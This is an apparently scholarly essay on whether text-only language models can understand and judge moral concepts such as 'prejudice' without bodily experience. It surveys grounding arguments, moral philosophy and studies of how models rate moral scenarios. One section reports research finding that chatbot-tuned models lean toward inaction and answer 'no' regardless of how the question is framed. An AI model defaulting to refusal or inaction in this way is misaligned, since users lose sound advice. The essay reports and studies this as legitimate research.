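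One influential experiment, with 57 participants, found that people judged more harshly after a bitter drink. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues repeated it in 2020 with 1,137 participants across 11 samples. They found a smaller overall effect, which they could not distinguish from zero.

People feel disgust at some wrongs and often condemn them in the language of disgust. But much of the apparent link between disgust and immorality may come from things that are both wrong and dirty. To separate the two, *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* included good deeds that carry a risk of infection, such as a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets. The link then largely disappeared.

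So a model that can't feel sick while reading about a betrayal probably isn't missing much that would change its judgement. These experiments can't show whether it missed something earlier, when it learned moral words, because every participant had known disgust since childhood, and that may have helped them learn what "degrading" or "defiled" means. The experiments also induced disgust that was unrelated to the offence, so they don't show whether disgust at the offence itself affects the judgement.

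### One missing experience or all of them

Each of these people has a body and a great deal of other experience. Blind people handle objects, and this seems to affect their concepts. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind people gestured about as often as sighted people for things they could handle, but relatively less often for animals and for things they couldn't handle. Locke thought a blind person could understand a description of a statue's shape, though not its colour, because they had felt shapes before. A text-only model has no sensory experience of shape or colour.

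People who lack one feeling still have others. Someone who has never felt pain may have felt grief or nausea, and can understand pain as similarly bad. Psychopathic offenders get angry and want things. Both groups have also lived among people who comforted them, lied to them or told them off. A text-only model has only descriptions of such treatment.

Experience may matter even if losing any one kind of it makes little difference. A child might learn that cruelty is bad from being hurt, from hearing another child cry, or from a parent's anger. A child who lacks one of these still has the other two, so studies of people who lack just one could each find only a small loss. A learner with none of the three might still lose a great deal.

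The comparison can also lead us to underestimate models. Llama's training text contains more words than anyone could hear in thousands of lifetimes. A blind person may not learn a fact that people rarely mention, such as the colour of an elephant, from listening, but that much text may still include it often enough for a model to learn it.

No group of people comes close to learning from words alone, as a text-only model does. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two and learned language mainly through touch. By her own account, she first understood that words name things when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other.

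## Does a moral concept need experience behind it?

Nobody learns moral words from text alone, so philosophers argue about such a learner using invented cases, including an octopus and a man raised in a sealed chamber. Most of these arguments are about meaning in general, so they apply to "vomit" and "prejudice" alike. Researchers disagree about this general question. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. An older dispute, over whether people judge right and wrong by feeling or by reasoning, is specifically about moral words.

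### The case for experience

Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, applied the symbol grounding problem to language models in a dialogue with GPT-4. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A definition can teach people a word only if they already know what the defining words refer to.
2. They may have learned some of those words from definitions too, but they can't have learned every word that way, or they could never have started.
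3. They must therefore have learned some words directly, by perceiving things, dealing with them and finding out when they were wrong.
4. A text-only model has learned no words directly, so it can't get meaning from definitions either.

Harnad thinks language models have no experience at all behind their words. In his view, a model is like a dictionary, whose words have meaning only for readers who bring their own experience to them. A person can understand a model's explanation of "prejudice", but the explanation means nothing to the model.

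People may need to learn only a small number of words directly from experience. Harnad and his colleagues treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. About 1,000 words were enough to define all the others, and many different sets of words would work. Presumably, then, no single sense is indispensable, which fits what blind people know about appearance. Someone who knew "group", "judge" and "unfair" could learn "prejudice" from a definition. But to a model that had learned no words directly, "prejudice" would be as meaningless as "vomit".

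Harnad offers what he calls hunches about why models nevertheless do so well. He thinks language has regularities of its own that help a model once it has an enormous amount of text. For example, the form of sentences may partly mirror what they describe, and neural networks may sort things into categories somewhat as people do. These suggestions make step 4 harder to defend. If text mirrors the world, a model has an indirect link to the world, and Harnad needs to show that an indirect link isn't enough. He also holds that understanding a sentence feels like something, and that GPT-4 has no such feeling, but he admits that nobody can explain why understanding should require a feeling.

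In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument with a story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on different islands. It learns to predict their messages so well that it can pose as one of them. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. As Piantadosi and Hill describe the problem in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut, however well it used the word.

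The story depends on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as the relation between words and what speakers want to achieve by using them. Text contains only the words, so they conclude that a learner can't get the relation from text.

A current model would probably give the islander sensible advice, since people have written plenty about bears and sticks, but that doesn't answer the point about the definition. Pavlick answers it by noting that people also use symbols to calculate. Someone who invents a private notation to solve a problem means something by it without intending to communicate with anyone. Meaning might therefore depend on what a system does with its symbols internally, which we can't find out just by knowing what it was trained on.

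The octopus analogy also fits "vomit" better than "prejudice", because a message sent over the cable can be an instance of prejudice but not of vomit. If one islander writes that the other's people are all thieves, the octopus has intercepted real prejudice. Language models' training text contains many such remarks, so it includes direct examples of prejudice, though not the kind that shows only in who gets interrupted at a meeting.

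The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou ties concepts even more closely to experience. In his theory, as Friedrich and colleagues describe it, the brain stores fragments of what a person has perceived and recombines them to represent a concept. Thinking of a cup partly re-enacts seeing one. Abstract concepts work the same way. People grasp that "there is a cup on the table" is true by imagining the cup, comparing it with what they see, and noticing that the two match. The experience of matching is part of their concept of truth. Thinking of prejudice might similarly re-enact the moment when an interviewer's face changed at the sound of a surname. A learner with no experiences could not represent concepts this way, because it would have nothing to re-enact.

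Brain imaging gives the theory some support. Understanding the word "kick", for example, activates brain areas similar to those active when people kick. But this shows only that people use experience when they think, not that every thinker must. One person may multiply by picturing an abacus and another by reciting tables, and both know what multiplication is. Friedrich and colleagues, who are sympathetic to grounded cognition, also think Barsalou's theory was more detailed than the evidence at the time could support.

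### Meaning from a word's role

Piantadosi and Hill reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. "Justice" and "wit" have meaning, but there is no object to point at. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on any particular object. If a country issued stamps made of clear glass, or stamps the size of a house, people would still recognise them as stamps. Roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The meaning lies in how the concept relates to paying, letters and delivery. Philosophers call these relations its conceptual role.

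The concept of prejudice fits this account well. A person who knows how prejudice relates to evidence, groups and unfair treatment can recognise a form they haven't encountered before, such as software that rejects applicants because of their postcodes.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal these conceptual roles because people who use the concepts wrote it. Similarly, astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them. Physicists have also shown that a single series of measurements is sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of a complicated system. Intuition is therefore a poor guide to how much a learner could recover from text. Whether models do recover conceptual roles is a question for experiments, and Piantadosi and Hill think the results so far are promising.

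They count a thing's appearance, and how pleasant or unpleasant it is, as possible parts of a concept's role, and accept that the octopus lacks some of these. By their account, a text-only model's concept of vomit would be incomplete but not empty.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that indefinitely many networks of concepts could be internally coherent, so something has to connect one of them to the actual world. This matters for morality because swapping "good", "kind" and "pleasant" with "bad", "cruel" and "painful" throughout the network would leave the pattern of connections much the same. The words in each group are related to one another in similar ways. Nothing in the pattern determines which group describes things worth pursuing, whereas a person learns this very early from pain.

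A defender could reply that a concept's role includes its connections to perception and action as well as to other concepts. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that even theories that base meaning on inference need these connections. Having the concept of prejudice would then involve judging that something one sees at a meeting is prejudice, and objecting because of that judgement. This answers the swapping problem, but only by requiring connections to perception and action that a text-only model mostly lacks.

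The evidence that models have learned conceptual roles is also uneven. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual role theory traditionally requires sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. Some of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence shows only how similar words are, and "fair" and "unfair" can score as very similar. Piantadosi and Hill also cite models' success at reasoning tasks, which is more relevant.

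Critics disagree about how much meaning a word's role could provide. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that it may be enough for "and" and "or", which don't refer to anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) holds that even "and" is meaningless when a model produces it.

### Referring to things one has never met

Other philosophers accept that words need a connection to the world, but argue that a speaker can get it second-hand. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives the example of Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano. It credits Peano with proving arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel actually did. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so he has referred to Peano even though he has never met him and his one substantial belief about him is wrong. If ants happened to trace the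 same sentence in the sand, they would refer to nobody.

The difference, according to Mandelkern and Linzen, is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano himself. People who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they rely on the community and its experts. The words in a language model's training text have the same kind of history. If the model counts as part of the community, its word "vomit" refers to vomit, even though the model has never smelled it.

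They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to send sensible messages such as "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that his words referred to things outside. But unlike a language model, Izzy has a body and presumably wants to get out, which may be partly why we readily accept him as a speaker.

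The main objection is that borrowing a word requires an intention. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes the philosopher Saul Kripke's condition that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as those they heard it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* uses a condition of this kind against Mandelkern and Linzen. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding, since small children refer to things without any thoughts about their language community. They leave open whether a model can have even a minimal intention of this sort.

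Even if they are right, referring to something takes little understanding of it. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so a model could refer to vomit or prejudice while understanding neither. It is also doubtful that "wrong" works like "Peano". In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined another planet where people use "wrong" to condemn things, as we do. Those people's use of the word goes back to breaking certain duties, while ours goes back to causing harm. If history fixed the meaning, the two peoples would be talking about different things. Yet they seem to disagree about what is wrong. The meaning of "wrong" apparently depends partly on its use in condemning things and guiding action, and a model can't inherit that use from the word's history alone.

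Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a different account of reference. On their account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and if evolution, learning or training kept the state *because* it carried that information. The second condition explains how a representation can be wrong, because it gives the state a function that it can fail to perform.

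Models can meet the first condition indirectly, much as most people learn about enriched uranium only from others. For the second, *The Vector Grounding Problem* by Coelho Mollo and Millière relies mainly on training with human feedback. Developers reward models for truthful answers, so success depends on facts about the world as well as on predicting the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière are less confident about base models, though they suggest in a later blog post that prediction may be enough in narrow domains such as board games.

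They conclude that a system needs neither senses nor a body to refer, and that having them doesn't guarantee reference. They imagine an implant that records everything a person perceives and does. A model trained to predict these recordings would link "vomit" to the sight, the smell and the retching, but it would still only be predicting them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters here but considers the problem unsolved.

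Relying on feedback is a problem for moral words because raters judge whether an answer is harmful as well as whether it is true. If training keeps a state because it helps the model avoid answers that raters call bigoted, the state may represent what those raters count as prejudice. They might miss prejudice against a group they know little about, and the model would then learn to miss it too.

A reader of the blog post objected that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could agree, because they claim only that a model's states can be about the world, and they say this doesn't amount to understanding or having a mind.

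### Can we settle the matter in advance?

Pavlick thinks it is too early to rule models out for lacking grounding. She proposes comparing the structure of a text-trained model's concepts with that of concepts grounded in perception. If the two structures matched exactly, any calculation with the grounded concepts would have an equivalent in the ungrounded ones, and it would be hard to say what grounding had added.

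Some experiments with colour words support her. She and a colleague gave models a few examples linking colour words to the numerical codes for those colours. The largest models could then match other colour words to their codes, much as someone who learns which way is north and which is east can work out south and west. Their accuracy was well above chance, though far from perfect. After examples that were mostly pinks and reds, one model could still identify navy.

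Colour is easier to test than prejudice because it has an agreed scale to compare models against. For prejudice, researchers could use people's ratings, associations or descriptions, on which models have done unevenly, but they would first have to decide which of these captures the concept. Someone who thinks moral concepts consist of feelings would choose a different comparison from someone who thinks they consist of reasons. Experiments alone therefore can't settle whether moral concepts need experience, although they can show that some of the arguments rest on false claims about what models learn.

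### Is morality made mostly of language?

*LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) argues that text suits moral concepts particularly well. It treats values as social objects. Fairness, for example, is what a society has made of it through a long history of rules, complaints and arguments. A child learns it from other people and changes it slightly by using the word in new ways. No one person's experience contains all of it, and a person's body and circumstances make their view more partial. The written record is more complete. The paper concludes that a model trained on enough of this record has already grasped morality "in concept" before any training on human preferences.

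They mean that the model has the whole range of competing ideas about fairness, not that it holds the correct one. They worry that later training narrows this range to the values of whoever does the training.

"Prejudice" is a good case for learning a moral concept from words. What counts as prejudice depends on which groups a society recognises, what it accepts as evidence, and what people have successfully complained about. People write about all of this, and some prejudice consists of writing. But Pock and colleagues acknowledge that text under-represents cultures with strong oral traditions and that models are less accurate about minority groups. The people who suffer most from a prejudice may also have had less chance than others to write about it.

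What a society says about a value can also differ from what the value requires. In a society whose writers nearly all defended slavery, a model trained on their work would accurately learn what people considered fair. The text would include the few critics too, but the statistics wouldn't show that they were right. Pock and colleagues themselves call society unfair and unjust, so they need a basis for that judgment other than the sum of what society has written. Their argument supports the claim that a model can learn that people condemn prejudice much better than it supports the claim that a model can tell what is wrong.

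The argument is weaker for "vomit". Vomit would smell sour even if nobody had ever written about it, and nausea isn't a convention. Some of the word's moral associations are social, such as the idea that it is degrading for a patient to lie in vomit while the nurses walk past. Text can teach a model that people consider this degrading, but they consider it degrading partly because of how vomit smells and feels, which text only describes.

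### Feeling or reasons?

Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement depends on feeling. In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume argued that someone who examines a wilful murder will find motives, actions and consequences, but will find its wrongness only by noticing their own disapproval. He also argued that moral judgements can't come from reasoning alone, because they move people to act and reasoning alone can't.

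The philosopher Jesse Prinz developed this view in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). He holds that judging prejudice to be wrong means having a lasting disposition to feel emotions such as anger at others' prejudice and guilt at one's own. A person can hold this judgement while feeling calm, just as people can love someone while thinking about something else. On this view, if a model has no feelings, it can know that people disapprove of prejudice, but it can't judge that prejudice is wrong.

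Shaun Nichols gives emotion a smaller role. In *Sentimental Rules* (2004), he argued that moral judgement combines a set of rules with emotions that give some of the rules special force. He had people judge breaches of etiquette, including a dinner guest who spits in his glass before drinking from it. People tended to say this would be wrong even if the host allowed it, which they didn't say about breaches that weren't disgusting. Those who were less easily disgusted were more willing to let the host decide. On this view, a model could learn from text the rules and which ones people take more seriously, but it would have no emotions to give any of them special force.

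People criticise their own feelings, which is a difficulty for sentimentalists. Someone who feels disgust at another culture's food may decide that the disgust is no reason to condemn anyone. If moral judgement consisted only of feelings, it would be hard to explain what makes some of them mistaken. Hume answered that people correct their feelings by taking a more general point of view, beyond their own interests. That is plausible, but it makes moral judgement depend heavily on reasoning.

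Rationalists give reasoning the central role in moral judgment. Immanuel Kant held that a lying promise is wrong because the liar couldn't consistently want everyone to make such promises, since nobody would then believe them. A rationalist could say something similar about a panel that rejects an applicant because of her surname. The panel has treated an irrelevant fact as a reason, and its members would object if someone did the same to them. A person can follow this argument without feeling nausea or anger, and the text a model learns from contains many arguments like it.

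But reasoning has to start from something that matters. The argument about the panel assumes that losing a job unfairly is bad for the applicant, and a learner that has never wanted or lost anything would have to take this on trust. Kantian rationalists also assume a reasoner that has its own aims and can bind itself to a principle, so they might well reject a model for lacking aims, though they would not reject it for lacking feelings. Their account is also less helpful with "vomit". No principle makes vomit disgusting, so a rationalist must take its unpleasantness as given when explaining why it is wrong to leave a patient in it.

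### Knowing, understanding and being moved

The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. In a 2009 article on moral testimony, she described Eleanor, who asks a trustworthy friend about eating meat and hears that it is wrong. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. To understand, she would need to be able to do several things, such as explain the reason in her own words and apply it to a similar case that her friend never mentioned. Hills thinks understanding matters because good people do the right thing for the right reasons.

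Knowing or understanding that an act is wrong is different from being motivated to avoid it. A landlord might know that it is wrong to turn away a tenant over an accent, explain exactly why, and do it anyway without feeling bad. Some philosophers say he can't sincerely believe it is wrong, while others say he believes it but doesn't care.

For each argument against models, the table shows what a text-only model lacks in the case of prejudice if the argument is sound. It includes the rationalist view for comparison.

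| Argument or view | Knowing that it is wrong | Understanding why | Being moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harnad; Bender and Koller | Denied, because the words have no meaning for the model | Denied | Denied, since there is no judgement to act on |
| Barsalou | Denied in the form that people have it | Denied where the reason is how something feels | Denied if motivation needs a re-enacted feeling |
| Hume and Prinz | Denied, except as knowledge that people condemn it | Facts about the act allowed; their moral importance denied | Denied |
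| Nichols | Knowledge of the rule allowed | Partly allowed | Denied, or much weaker |
| Rationalists | Allowed | Allowed if the model can follow the reasons | Depends on whether it has aims of its own |

The arguments in favour of models also support different conclusions. Reference through a language community would make a model's sentences about something, which knowledge requires, but it would give the model no more than Luke has. Pock and colleagues' argument supports the claim that models know what people condemn. Only Piantadosi and Hill's argument bears directly on understanding, because the abilities Hills lists consist largely of drawing the right inferences. None of these arguments supports the claim that a model cares.

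A text-only model resembles Eleanor in that everything it knows about morality comes from what others wrote. But its training text also contains explanations, counterexamples and arguments about hard cases, and a person can get from testimony to understanding by working through such material. To find out whether a model has done so, researchers would have to change the details of a case and see whether its verdict and its explanation change together. For example, if the panel rejected the applicant because she had lied about her qualifications, the model's verdict should no longer be that she has a grievance, whatever her surname.

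Explanations that involve bodily suffering are harder to test this way. A model can explain that the patient left lying in vomit risks infection, feels ashamed and has a right to better care. A person who has been through this would give the same reasons, and might add only that it is much worse than it sounds.

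## Does missing experience make moral judgement less reliable?

Xiang and colleagues warned that a model that knows suffering only from descriptions might misjudge how severe a harm is, or respond badly in a critical situation, even if it answers direct questions correctly. They didn't test any judgements, but called for research connecting word associations to behaviour. That would mean measuring both in the same model, which no published study seems to have done. Other researchers have tested models' judgements without measuring word associations and found many failures, but most of these have likelier explanations than the lack of a body.

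### What the warning predicts

People judge some wrongs partly by what the victim feels. Knowing how much a scald hurts helps them judge how bad it is to scald someone, while knowing the rules and who loses out is mostly enough to judge copying an exam answer. If text conveys pain, nausea and humiliation poorly, a model should make larger errors about scalding, or about leaving a patient in vomit, than about cheating.

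A model without experience might have most trouble ranking painful or degrading acts by severity, so its errors needn't all be underestimates. Similarly, a person who has never been burned knows that burns are bad, but may not know how much worse a scald is than a sunburn.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* describes the theory of dyadic morality, according to which moral judgement is largely a matter of perceiving that one person has harmed another. If this is right, people may also judge cheating by the harm to its victims, and missing experience could affect judgements about both harm and cheating. Equal errors on the two would then be weaker evidence against the warning about missing experience.

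Other causes could also make a model's judgements unreliable. The table shows roughly what we would expect from each.

| Possible cause | Where errors should appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Missing experience | Mostly on pain, nausea and humiliation, in base models as well as tuned ones | Information about what those experiences are like |
| Preference training | In tuned models but not in the base models they came from | Different training |
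| Sensitivity to wording | On any topic, when the wording changes but the case doesn't | Training on varied wordings |
| Weak reading or reasoning | On any topic, especially in unusual cases | A stronger model, or more reasoning before the answer |

### Telling good from bad, and bad from worse

In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. The scenarios ranged from minor wrongs, such as yelling at a server, to severe ones. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 of the scenarios. They recruited 374 people in the United States, who each rated either the original scenarios or altered versions on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). On the originals, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated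 with people's at 0.99.

That figure is almost no evidence of how well GPT-4o-mini judges severity. Sixteen of the scenarios are good deeds and fourteen are bad. If a program had given every good deed the same high score and every bad deed the same low score, its scores would also have correlated with people's averages at 0.99. Among the fourteen bad deeds alone, the published averages for people and GPT-4o-mini correlate at only about 0.56.

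Part of the reason is that the model rated all fourteen bad deeds as worse than people did. Its ratings were near the bottom of the scale, between −3.5 and −4, while people's averages ran from about −2 to −3.5. A model that rates nearly everything as terrible judges severity poorly, but this is a different fault from failing to appreciate how much something hurts.

### One letter changed

Schröder and colleagues altered each scenario to change its meaning while keeping most of the words. In one original, a man cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". The altered version changes one letter, so that he does it "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82.

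This is the sharpest available test for reliance on surface wording. In ordinary scenarios, the words and the meaning lead to the same verdict. A model that understood the humiliation would condemn the original, but so would one that had only learned that sentences about shaming elders tend to appear alongside condemnation. Only the first model should change its rating for the altered version.

| Original | Altered version | People's ratings | GPT-4o-mini's ratings |
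|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win | Running on the course to win | −2.5, then 1.2 | −3.8, then −3.9 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | Closing it on an elderly mosquito | −2.4, then 1.2 | −3.5, then −3.3 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Campaigning to free rightfully convicted ones | 2.6, then −1.4 | 3.9, then 3.8 |
| Breaking a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | Taking his hand to gain information | −2.3, then −1.2 | −3.9, then −2.6 |

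Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and those of Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) by 1.18. Ratings from Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, changed by 1.25. On the altered scenarios, the four models' correlations with people's ratings fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

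Some of the altered scenarios are very odd, and people disagreed about them more than about the originals, so their average ratings are a less certain standard. A model might also have treated "shave" as a misprint, despite instructions that surprising words were not errors. But neither point justifies a rating of −3.9 for running a marathon on the marathon course.

Missing experience is a poor explanation for these failures. People can see that staying on the course isn't cheating without having run a marathon or felt humiliated. Schröder and colleagues think that models respond to similar strings of words more than to similar meanings. That fits GPT-4o-mini well but Llama less well, since Llama changed its ratings about three times as much. Neither model has a body, so experience can't explain why Llama did better.

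The four models are also old, and none was built to reason at length before answering. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this test on the leading models of 2026. Those models would probably do better, but newer models don't always improve in this way. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* gave 52 models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and found that updated versions were not always closer to people's choices.

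### Comparing bodily harm with cheating

Schröder and colleagues published the ratings for each scenario, so we can roughly check the prediction about bodily harm. Six of the bad deeds involve pain, injury or death: breaking the combatant's hand, executing surrendering troops, trapping stray cats to kill them, whipping a pony, leaving children in a hot car, and shaking a baby until it suffers brain damage. Two involve degradation: shaming the elder and eating pizza off a corpse in a morgue. Four involve cheating or dishonesty: copying exam answers, taking the marathon shortcut, spending public money on one's own house, and spreading a false rumour about a colleague. The other two, a man isolating his wife and the closing lift door, don't clearly fit any of these groups.

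| Kind of act | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average | Average gap | Average gap on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, injury or death (6) | −2.7 | −3.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Degradation (2) | −2.9 | −4.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Cheating and dishonesty (4) | −2.7 | −3.8 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

On the original scenarios, the gap between the model's judgements and people's is almost the same for bodily harm, cheating and degradation. On the altered versions, the gap is slightly smaller for bodily harm than for cheating. It is larger for degradation, but that result depends heavily on the scenario about the elder's beard, and the altered version of that scenario contains no degradation for the model to misjudge.

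Twelve scenarios and one small model can't answer the question, especially when the harms are so blatant. Reading is enough to learn that shaking a baby until its brain is damaged is terrible. A better test would use finer differences, such as between an hour of nausea and a day of it, and compare them with equally fine differences in unfairness. It would also need ratings from people who had been through the experiences, since other people might be guessing too.

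Xiang and colleagues' figures don't support the prediction either. When they spread moral scores through Llama's associations, the results matched their dictionary of moral words best for care (0.46) and sanctity (0.44), the foundations closest to suffering and disgust, and less well for fairness (0.32). But people's associations showed the same order, so some foundations may be easier to score with this news-based dictionary.

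Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) also report a result that goes against the prediction, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. Participants compared explanations of why an act was wrong, some written by people and some by GPT-4. Half the acts directly harmed someone, and the rest broke social conventions. Participants rated the model's explanations more highly, and its advantage was larger for the harmful acts. The researchers suggest that the model may have been more impartial and nuanced. But participants were rating the quality of the explanations, and a good explanation of why hitting someone is wrong doesn't require an accurate sense of how much it hurts.

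### A preference for doing nothing

Some failures seem to come from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 realistic dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

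In the moral dilemmas, the models were more biased towards doing nothing than people were, even when acting would have helped more people. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model tends to answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call, so its advice depends on which question the user asks.

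In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) reports that both biases also appeared when the researchers reworded the dilemmas for 474 more people, and when they used everyday problems from a Reddit forum. People's answers stayed fairly stable. The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems, which seems inconsistent with a general indifference to others' interests. However, training could have taught them to sound generous.

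In the last experiment, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the base model and Centaur did not. All three lack the experience of feeling something on a roommate's behalf, so missing experience can't explain the difference. The chatbot training probably does. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from attempts to match what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

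A base model can avoid a bias without judging well. One that answered at random, for example, would say "yes" and "no" equally often. Centaur avoided the preference for "no", but it still failed to follow people's judgements when Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of a scenario.

### When the case stays the same

A good judge's verdict depends on the facts of a case and not on how they are presented. Models can fail to respond to changes in the facts, and they often respond to changes in presentation as well. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, which no theory of embodiment predicts.

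*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested longer and more natural cases, using 2,939 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. A separate model rewrote the posts in various ways while keeping the central conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was to blame, or declined to give a verdict.

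Models sometimes change their verdicts by chance, so the researchers first measured how much the answers varied when nothing changed. They asked about each of 200 posts fifteen times and calculated the normalised entropy:

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

K is the number of possible verdicts (five), and pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. If one answer out of fifteen differs from the rest, the result is 0.15. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, so for most posts it must have given the same verdict every time. DeepSeek averaged 0.157.

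Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, since the models' verdicts varied on 4% to 13% of posts even without edits. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. One version replaced the narrator with "the main person", and another kept the first person but removed the forum's own language. Verdicts were least stable when the original verdict was that nobody was to blame.

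A change in point of view is sometimes relevant. People who tell a story against themselves may seem more honest than people described by someone else, and human readers might change their verdicts too. The effect of the instructions is harder to defend. Different structured ways of asking for a verdict produced the same one only 67.6% of the time. That part of the study used equal numbers of posts from each blame category, so unstable cases were probably over-represented, but the figure is still low for questions about the same events.

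Results from newer models are more encouraging. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight contemporary models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added distractions, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat. The distractions often changed how many features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

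Kilov and colleagues measured this by turning each list into a vector and checking how close the vectors were. This avoids having another model mark the answers, which would require already knowing that the marker was morally sensitive. But it can't show that the first list was right. If a model overlooked a patient's humiliation in both the plain and cluttered versions of a case, it would count as stable. Naming the same features also doesn't guarantee the same decision. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, irrelevant negative material affected which actions models chose.

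Wording probably still affects models' moral judgements to some degree, although current models seem good at finding the moral content of a cluttered text. We can infer little from either finding about how well models judge severity, because a model could list "the patient is in pain" every time and still give it too little weight.

### Good advice and moral competence

In 2025 Dillion and colleagues went beyond ratings and had people judge moral advice. Schröder and colleagues report that participants found GPT-4o's reasoning slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of either a representative sample of Americans or the expert ethicist who writes the advice column in the *New York Times*. Participants could still tell which answers came from the model.

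This is good evidence that a model can write moral advice people respect, but weaker evidence that the advice is sound, because a calm and thorough answer can be wrong. Readers' opinions of the source also affect what they accept. *A moral Turing test* found that participants preferred AI judgements more strongly in complex scenarios, yet agreed more with justifications they believed a person had written, regardless of the actual author.

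Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) propose stricter tests in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They distinguish moral performance, which means giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. It will have read most of the standard test questions and what philosophers said about them.

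They therefore recommend testing models on new cases, designed so that familiar text suggests the wrong answer, and varying one detail at a time. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, gave examples to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model should treat that detail as relevant, but not whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday.

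Schröder and colleagues' altered scenarios test whether a model responds to the first kind of detail, and Kilov and colleagues' distractions test whether it ignores the second. A model needs to pass both tests, because it could pass the second just by giving every case the same verdict. It could also pass the first by reacting to every new word, but then it would change its verdict over the Tuesday as well as the surprise party.

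Haas and colleagues also ask for evaluations suited to different cultures, because people disagree about many moral questions and developers sell the same model worldwide. May does not think current systems have moral competence, though he allows that future ones might.

Researchers could adapt these proposals to the question of experience by changing the temperature of the water in a scalding case, or how long a patient waited for help, and checking whether a model's rating changed by about as much as people's. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* for going further than ratings of short scenarios, because existing tests mostly check whether a model matches human judgements, which may not measure the abilities it needs in real use. Written scenarios also tell the model about the humiliation, when experience may be most useful for noticing it in the first place.

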